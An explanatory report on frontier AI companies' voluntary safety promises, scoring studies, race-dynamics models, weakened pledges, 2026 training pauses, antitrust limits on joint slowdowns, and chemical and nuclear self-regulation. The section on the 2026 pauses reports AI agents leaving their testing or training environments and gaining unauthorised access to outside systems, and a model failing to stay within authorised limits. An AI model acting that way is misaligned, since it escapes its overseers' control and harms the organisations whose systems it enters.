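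The median score fell furthest below the best existing practice in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most had no senior executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Banks commonly have both, and AI companies could adopt them without any advance in AI research.

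The companies that signed the Seoul promise agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Many frameworks also commit the company only to what it "may consider" or finds "appropriate". A company that says it may consider a pause if risks become severe can meet the Seoul deadline and still go ahead in almost any circumstances without breaking its word.

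SaferAI judged the text of each company's framework, so a company would get the same score whether it did more than its framework requires or ignored it entirely. Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders rarely check which of these happens.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The most recent broad review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It evaluates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

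| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Among the first 16 Seoul signatories | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
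| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

Signing in Seoul was a poor predictor of a company's grade. Signatories hold the top five places and also the last one. Z.ai was among the first 16 signatories and Alibaba was not, but their frameworks have the same grade. The reviewers were more positive about some specific practices. For example, they credited OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits.

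They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative in place.

Readers can't conclude much from small changes in grade. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 boundary. Reviewers could also weigh the indicators as they liked, and the panel had gained a new member.

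The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so it isn't a neutral observer. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can reasonably decline both and still keep all its promises.

The index and the SaferAI study both rank Anthropic first, but this partly reflects shared material. For the index's grades on safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected, although its own reviewers did the grading. The agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the two assessments were independent.

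The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing grades will pressure companies. Grading depends on companies disclosing enough information, and disclosure may be getting worse. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score in an academic index of AI developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. Some of that fall comes from new indicators and newly added companies, so it's unclear how much any one company changed.

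### Was Google's model card late?

On 25 March 2025, Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model yet. It published the model card, which covers safety tests as well as performance, 22 days later, on 16 April. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise.

Before the card appeared, Google explained the delay to TechCrunch by calling the March release "experimental". It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model became generally available. After the letter, Google maintained that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

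The promises cover a release like this one. In 2023 Google agreed to report publicly on significant new models, including the safety evaluations it had run, and in Seoul it reaffirmed that it would report capabilities and limitations. Neither text makes an exception for experimental releases. Such an exception would make little sense for a model the public can use, because people face the same risks whatever the company calls the release.

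But neither text sets a date for the report. The letter's signatories could fairly object that people used a frontier model for three weeks without the information Google had promised, even though Google did later publish it. The delay defeated much of the purpose of the promise without clearly breaking its wording. If the companies had agreed to publish the report on the day of release, the delay would clearly have broken the promise.

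The model card alone could not have shown whether Google tested the model properly. The Seoul signatories also promised to assess risks before deployment, and the date a company publishes its card does not show whether it did those assessments on time or carefully.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on the alignment of AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. This looks like the kind of promise that critics of vague principles want, because it specifies an amount, a purpose and a time frame.

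OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

When US senators asked about the promise that summer, OpenAI answered that it had always meant safety work across the whole company, not just one team. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which OpenAI introduced the team and the computing power together and said the computing power had a single purpose, the alignment of superintelligence. Company-wide safety work can include filters for its current chatbot. OpenAI gave no figures for either interpretation.

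OpenAI's promise was also less generous than many people thought, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023 rather than a fifth of all the computing power it would go on to use. Only OpenAI knows how much it had secured, but suppose it was 100 units. The company would then owe alignment research 20 units by July 2027, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If it used 500 units in 2025, that year's five would be 1% of the total.

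The four years have not ended, so nobody can say for certain that OpenAI has broken the promise, but accounts from former staff suggest that it failed the team it had announced. Checking whether OpenAI is providing the promised share of computing power would require knowing its 2023 total, the amount used for alignment each year since, and what counts as alignment work.

### Which promises companies keep

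Companies most reliably keep promises that cost little and help the business, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The strongest comparison comes from a single White House commitment, under which all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Companies could have put all of this in the same document, so a general dislike of publishing can't explain the difference. Test results cost more to produce and may embarrass the company.

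Promises to give outsiders access show a similar pattern. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government's testers access to their models. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, four developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so.

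It is less clear that companies keep specific promises better than vague ones. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research, which could mean almost anything, and just one earned the point for a programme to detect insider threats, which is quite specific. The researchers accepted modest evidence for the vague promises, so this comparison overstates how well companies kept them. The Seoul deadline suggests that setting a date helps, at least when a company only has to publish something. Specific wording reliably makes a failure easier to see, as with Z.ai's missing framework.

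Companies also seem to do well on promises that outsiders can see them keep, but this is nearly circular, because Wang and colleagues could only award points for what they could see. Securing model weights came last in their study, and it's also one of the things companies have the best reasons to keep private. Most companies may have neglected it, or several may have done good work in secret. Public documents don't show which is true, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about theft.

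This evidence comes from a small group of companies, and the only full scoring of promises against conduct stops at the end of 2024. The contrast between 16 companies and five is large enough to hold despite some scoring errors, but such errors could change the ranking of commitments in the middle of the table, where three averages lie within one percentage point.

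## Why do promises give way when they become costly?

A company that keeps a costly safety promise while its rivals do not may lose the market to them, so competition gives every company a reason to weaken its promises. In this race dynamic, each developer gains by taking less care than its rivals, although all would be better off if all took care. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each weakened a promise since 2025, and each cited competition. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training without waiting for their rivals, apparently because accidents had made carelessness look riskier.

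### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. If both take precautions, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50 on average. If only one skips them, it saves time and has an 80% chance of winning, but it creates a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize whoever wins. It can then expect 80% of 90, or 72, and its careful rival can expect 18. If both skip precautions, the chance of disaster is 20% and each can expect 40.

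| | Rival takes care | Rival skips care |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 50 | 18 |
| Company skips care | 72 | 40 |
| Gain from skipping care | 22 | 22 |

A company gains 22 by skipping care, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip it and expect 40 each, though they could have had 50 each if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise doesn't change the numbers in the table, so a company that cares only about the prize still has the same reason to skip care, even if it is certain that its rival will keep its word.

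A penalty makes care the better choice once the expected penalty, the chance of detection times the fine, exceeds 22. If an inspector catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 44. If the inspector catches one in ten, it has to be more than 220. That is over twice the value of the prize and perhaps more than the company owns, so large fines are a poor substitute for good inspection.

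A company's own losses from an accident work in the same way. Taking care is worthwhile once the expected loss from skipping it exceeds 22. Skipping care adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so the disaster would have to cost the company more than 220 on top of the lost prize. Harm to other people doesn't affect the calculation unless someone makes the company pay for it.

The dilemma also depends on how much speed a company gains by skipping care. If skipping care raised its chance of winning from 50% to only 55%, its expected payoff against a careful rival would be 49.5, slightly less than if it took care. Skipping care becomes the better choice only when it raises that chance above about 56%.

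*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a big advantage and a disaster hits all players, and finds that they race no matter how large the disaster is. This could happen, for example, if each company expects a careless rival to cause the disaster anyway. Its own restraint would then prevent nothing, so the size of the loss would not affect its choice.

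*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the race to build artificial general intelligence looks like a prisoner's dilemma to those who favour racing, but disputes that racing serves their interests. It argues that they overestimate the benefits, underestimate the risks, and forget that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. In the example above, a company that skips care to get 72 will likewise end up with 40 if its rival notices and does the same.

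### More teams, more enmity and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

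A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a rival's success is worth to the losers depends on their enmity. At an enmity of 0, they value it as much as winning themselves, and at 1, they consider it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, which happens at

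> safety level = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with the maximum capability set to 1. At that value, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. The last three columns show the chance of disaster.

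| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case, and the paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. The winner among many teams is then likely to be highly capable, and such teams have little need to take risks.

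More surprisingly, the danger increases when every team knows the others' capabilities, because the leader then bases its safety level on the size of its lead. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a safety level of 0.8, while a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.1.

This is awkward for voluntary guidelines that ask for transparency, since companies disclose their AI systems' capabilities more readily than their safety evaluations. If the model is right, openness about capabilities is the kind most likely to speed up a race. However, the model leaves out whether teams know if their rivals are keeping their safety promises, and that knowledge might slow a race down. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

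The percentages mean little for real companies, because the model has one finish line, one winner and no penalties. The model is more useful for seeing which changes make a race safer or more dangerous.

### Free to sign, costly to break

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues compared voluntary promises with penalties for all risky development. They built on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and costs more. In their simulation, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn the most. Unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but may lose everything in a disaster.

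The best choice for the developers depends on how likely a disaster is. Below about 33%, they earn more as a group by taking the risk, because the extra speed outweighs the prizes they lose. Above about 78%, each developer takes care out of self-interest. Only the range between those figures needs outside intervention, because the developers would earn more as a group if everyone took care, but each is tempted not to.

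A regulator that punishes all unsafe development can help when the risk is in the middle range, but when the risk is low it discourages developers from taking risks worth taking. The regulator may also not know which range a new technology falls in until it is widely used.

Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to sign a safety agreement. If a signatory breaks the agreement, either the partner it cheated or an institution slows it down, while developers that never signed can take risks freely. When the risk was low, most developers declined to sign and worked fast. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was to sign, take care only with partners who had also signed, and punish cheats. Developers that refused to sign couldn't exploit these signatories, because the signatories took no care when racing against them.

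The agreement worked less well when punishing a cheat hurt the punisher as much as the cheat. Some developers then signed it but took no precautions. The results therefore support voluntary promises with a penalty for breaking them, which Han and colleagues think companies could arrange through legal contracts. They don't support promises like the Accord, which has no penalty.

The model also overstates how much risk is worth taking, because it counts only the developers' losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, risks would stop being worth taking well below 33%. And it assumes that partners or institutions can see when a signatory cheats, but outsiders often cannot tell when AI companies do.

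### Why companies might still cooperate

Companies in other industries also benefit from speed without abandoning safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of drug companies, which gain by reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product.

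The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers struggle to judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it could harm are not customers. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company could pay.

They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to numbers in the two-company table: a large shared gain if both take care (the 50), a small loss for a company whose rival cheats (the 18), a small gain from cheating (the 72), and a bad result for everyone if both cheat (the 40). A large enough change in any of these numbers can alter what the companies do.

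The remaining condition is trust, which makes no difference in the original table because each company does better by cheating whatever the other does. But suppose customers avoid a careless company when they have a careful alternative, and the 72 falls to 45. Each company would then take care if it expected the other to, and skip care if it didn't. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a recent model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a similar situation, in which both sides would like to pause but each fears that the other won't. In that model, a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for any agreement.

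Repeating the race can help too. Suppose the two companies race again with each new generation of models, and a company that has been cheated never takes care again. The company that cheats gains 22 once, then loses 10 in every later round, getting 40 instead of 50. Cheating therefore leaves a company worse off if it expects three or more further rounds. Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a continuing race, though they warn that very rapid progress would make it more like a single round.

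They also question whether being first is worth as much as companies assume, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. To encourage cooperation, they recommend joint research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards, and correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development. Companies could still compete under these proposals, but not by spending less on safety.

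### Three promises that companies weakened

In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security, among other aims. Keeping the pledge would have meant giving up military business, rather than releasing a safer product later.

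In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, since the release could change the risks the public faced. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make no adjustment that meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm.

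A reasonable argument for this clause is that blocking dangerous requests to one model achieves less if criminals can use an equally capable model without safeguards. But the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If OpenAI had eight rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of making such a release in a given year, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of them did.

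Anthropic's change went further. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

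We would expect these explanations from the two-company example, but they are weak evidence of motive. A company that only wanted more revenue could also cite competition, which sounds better. The timing is more informative, because all three companies changed a rule in general terms instead of waiting until a particular decision forced them to break it. Rewriting a promise in advance is less embarrassing than breaking it, and the Seoul commitments allowed companies to change their approach if they explained why.

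Some companies now make their restraint conditional on that of their competitors. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying that it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner." This resembles the successful strategy in the simulation by Han and colleagues, but it lacks the signed agreement and the penalty. Conditional promises have no effect if every company waits for the others to go first.

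### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each later stopped some of their work unilaterally, after incidents in which AI agents left their testing or training environments and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training meant to prepare its latest models for release. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reported that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

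OpenAI stopped again after a new incident on 20 September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It did not announce the resumption until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

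During the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions had a cost of care, meaning what a developer gives up in time, money or market share by taking a safety measure. But 11 days is about 3% of a year, and a company with a lead of several months could lose that much time and still be ahead. The pauses show that companies will voluntarily accept a small disadvantage, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would accept one as large as the fall from 50 to 18 in the example.

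Some of the changes have lasted longer than the pauses. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, on stored web pages. Profile.ru adds that OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of the most capable models, which it estimates takes extra computing power equal to about 20% of what those models use. A company could use that computing power to make its models more capable instead, so it will still be tempted to cut the monitoring after public attention has moved on.

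### Principle, accidents or expected regulation?

The damage that accidents can do to a company best explains the training pauses. Both companies known to have paused had had their own incidents, and OpenAI resumed once it judged that it had strengthened its defences. OpenAI also had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which could make customers trust it less.

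An accident can change a company's decision without changing its values. Suppose the incidents convinced both companies in the example that skipping care adds 40 percentage points to the chance of disaster, rather than 10. A careless company's expected payoff against a careful rival would then be 48, less than the 50 it would get by taking care, so it would take care out of pure self-interest.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument when he declined to endorse a coordinated slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he said laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive works for faults customers can see, but much less well for a hidden fault in a popular model or for harm to people who never bought it.

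Investors may have added to the pressure. Clubic reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially over the summer to go public. A serious accident just before a share sale would be unusually expensive, which gives both companies a reason to be cautious, but their caution might not last after the sale.

Expected regulation is a weaker explanation. President Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". OpenAI began its second pause anyway. It may still have worried about regulation by Congress, the states or foreign governments, but it had little reason to expect strict federal rules soon.

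Principle is harder to rule out as a motive. According to Axios, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. The best evidence for principle is the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI acted on internal tests rather than a public accident involving that model. But after two incidents in three months, OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to avoid another. A clearer test would be a long, expensive pause by a company that had no recent accidents and was falling behind its competitors.

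### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those in OpenAI's July incident, but more capable, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

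He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing would give companies enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

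Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. It made no similar commitment to limit its pace, the step most likely to help its rivals if it acts alone. Amodei acknowledged the difficulty. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he called regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

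Critics see a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown could help it keep its lead. The American Conservative objects that established companies can comply with burdensome rules more easily than new ones can. Both points give good reason to check who benefits from the details of any plan. They don't show that Amodei is insincere, because a company that truly wanted to slow down would also ask for rules that bound its rivals.

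In November, Amodei (2026) moved further towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

He also defended his older idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. If he is right, competition for staff makes taking care more valuable and shrinks the gain of 22 in the example.

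The evidence for this is his own experience, and he acknowledges that although a company influences others more when it leads, staying in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate, so persuading others to copy them would not justify a faster race.

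### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Companies could escape the two-company dilemma by signing a binding agreement, but US antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. A company is free to slow down by itself, but it would then lose ground to its competitors.

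The first legal challenge came on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google, seeking to represent paying customers across the country. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs base their claim of an agreement largely on the public replies that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave to Amodei on the day he published. They also cite the statement AI employees signed in July. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to companies slowing down individually.

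Amodei had anticipated the problem. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits. By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But Altman wrote publicly that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety.

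Antitrust officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate cooperation on safety was already legal.

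Mondaq notes that a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity gives companies some reassurance about sharing technical information on threats, but doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

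Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had limited their options by talking about slower development, since antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they would have been safer developing joint safety procedures and accepting any delay those caused.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. The two-company example supports him under its assumptions, because together the companies can expect 100 if both take care and 80 if neither does. But a judge would have to accept the estimated chance of disaster, and estimates for real AI systems are far less certain than the numbers in an example.

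Antitrust law can also prevent companies from agreeing to be less careful. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies to adopt only the minimum safeguards could raise the same objection.

Mondaq suggests that companies reduce the legal risk by keeping any cooperation narrow, making their own decisions independently, and using the Justice Department's existing process for reviewing business plans in advance. These precautions suit shared safety tests better than a joint speed limit, which works only if companies give up some of their freedom to decide. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies could comply without an agreement with their rivals.

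## When has self-regulation worked in other fields?

Self-regulation has worked best where outsiders could shut down careless members or cut off their funding. US nuclear plant owners set up a demanding inspection body after an accident in 1979. Genetic researchers paused some risky experiments in 1974 and later accepted rules tied to their grants. The chemical industry's programme had no comparable penalty, and its members seem to have cut pollution no faster than other companies. Frontier AI companies resemble the nuclear industry in some ways, but they compete much harder with each other and don't need a US licence to operate.

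### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to restore trust by itself.

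The industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. Companies had to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution. One required the "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

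Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one.

In 1992, campaigners tested the programme's promise of openness by calling 192 participating facilities and asking nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% of the facilities responded, and only 17% of those answered every question.

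King and Lenox used a federal database in which US factories must report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of the same size in the same industry.

Companies that took part in Responsible Care were dirtier than their peers at the start and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is reasonable evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

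Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade, so many members could have truthfully advertised a large reduction. Only a comparison with non-members showed that the programme might have caused none of it.

King and Lenox blame opportunism. Outsiders could not tell which members were making an effort, so membership protected a company's image either way, and the dirtiest companies had the most to gain from that protection. They also think the industry's goal of protecting its reputation mattered. Fishermen who overfish lose the fish they depend on, but a chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly if people notice, so its trade association can help it by improving public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

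In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later questioned the method but reached the same main conclusion. They objected that companies that choose to join may differ from others in ways that also affect their pollution. After correcting for this with information about each company's other plants, they still found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size among 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In some versions of the analysis, members' plants became 7–9% worse than comparable plants on toxic air pollution.

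The programme may have done more for safety. Li and colleagues report that the same two economists found fewer accidents among participants between 1988 and 2001. Li and colleagues found no such benefit for the period from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that it may have been limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### What certification added

The chemical industry accepted part of the criticism. When Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required every member to have independent auditors certify its management system.

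Certification had no measurable effect on average. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 participating and non-participating plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

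The most likely reason is that certification did not require any particular level of emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of the emissions study, explain that companies had to show auditors that they had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, so a company with modest goals could pass. Certification also had less to add by 2002, when the law covered 75% of the activities in the original Responsible Care programme, up from 13% in 1988.

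Outside checks may still help despite these results. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that if the Accord's external auditors only confirm that each company has internal controls, a company could pass without making its models any safer.

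### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting legal requirements was not enough and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities that owned nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, the institute inspected each plant about every 17 months, using standards stricter than the law required. It had no legal authority over the utilities, so it relied mainly on peer pressure. The inspection teams included staff on loan from other plants, who knew how a reactor should be run and where colleagues might cut corners.

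The institute also gave each plant a numerical grade. At a closed session of its annual conference for senior managers, chief executives saw the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive at one nuclear company told Claims Journal (2010) that those with poor results were "really challenged by their peers" about what they had done and how they would improve.

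Nuclear plant owners had good reason to care about each other's plants. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) comes from the industry's belief that a disaster at one plant would hurt every company that owned a reactor. Part of that harm would be financial, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers.

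Insurance also gave plants a reason to care about their grades. James Ellis, who led the institute, listed insurance rates among its tools for holding plants accountable. Jack Devanney, a blogger who thinks highly of the institute and poorly of the government's inspectors, claims that a plant that wasn't a member would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, plants had little choice about joining.

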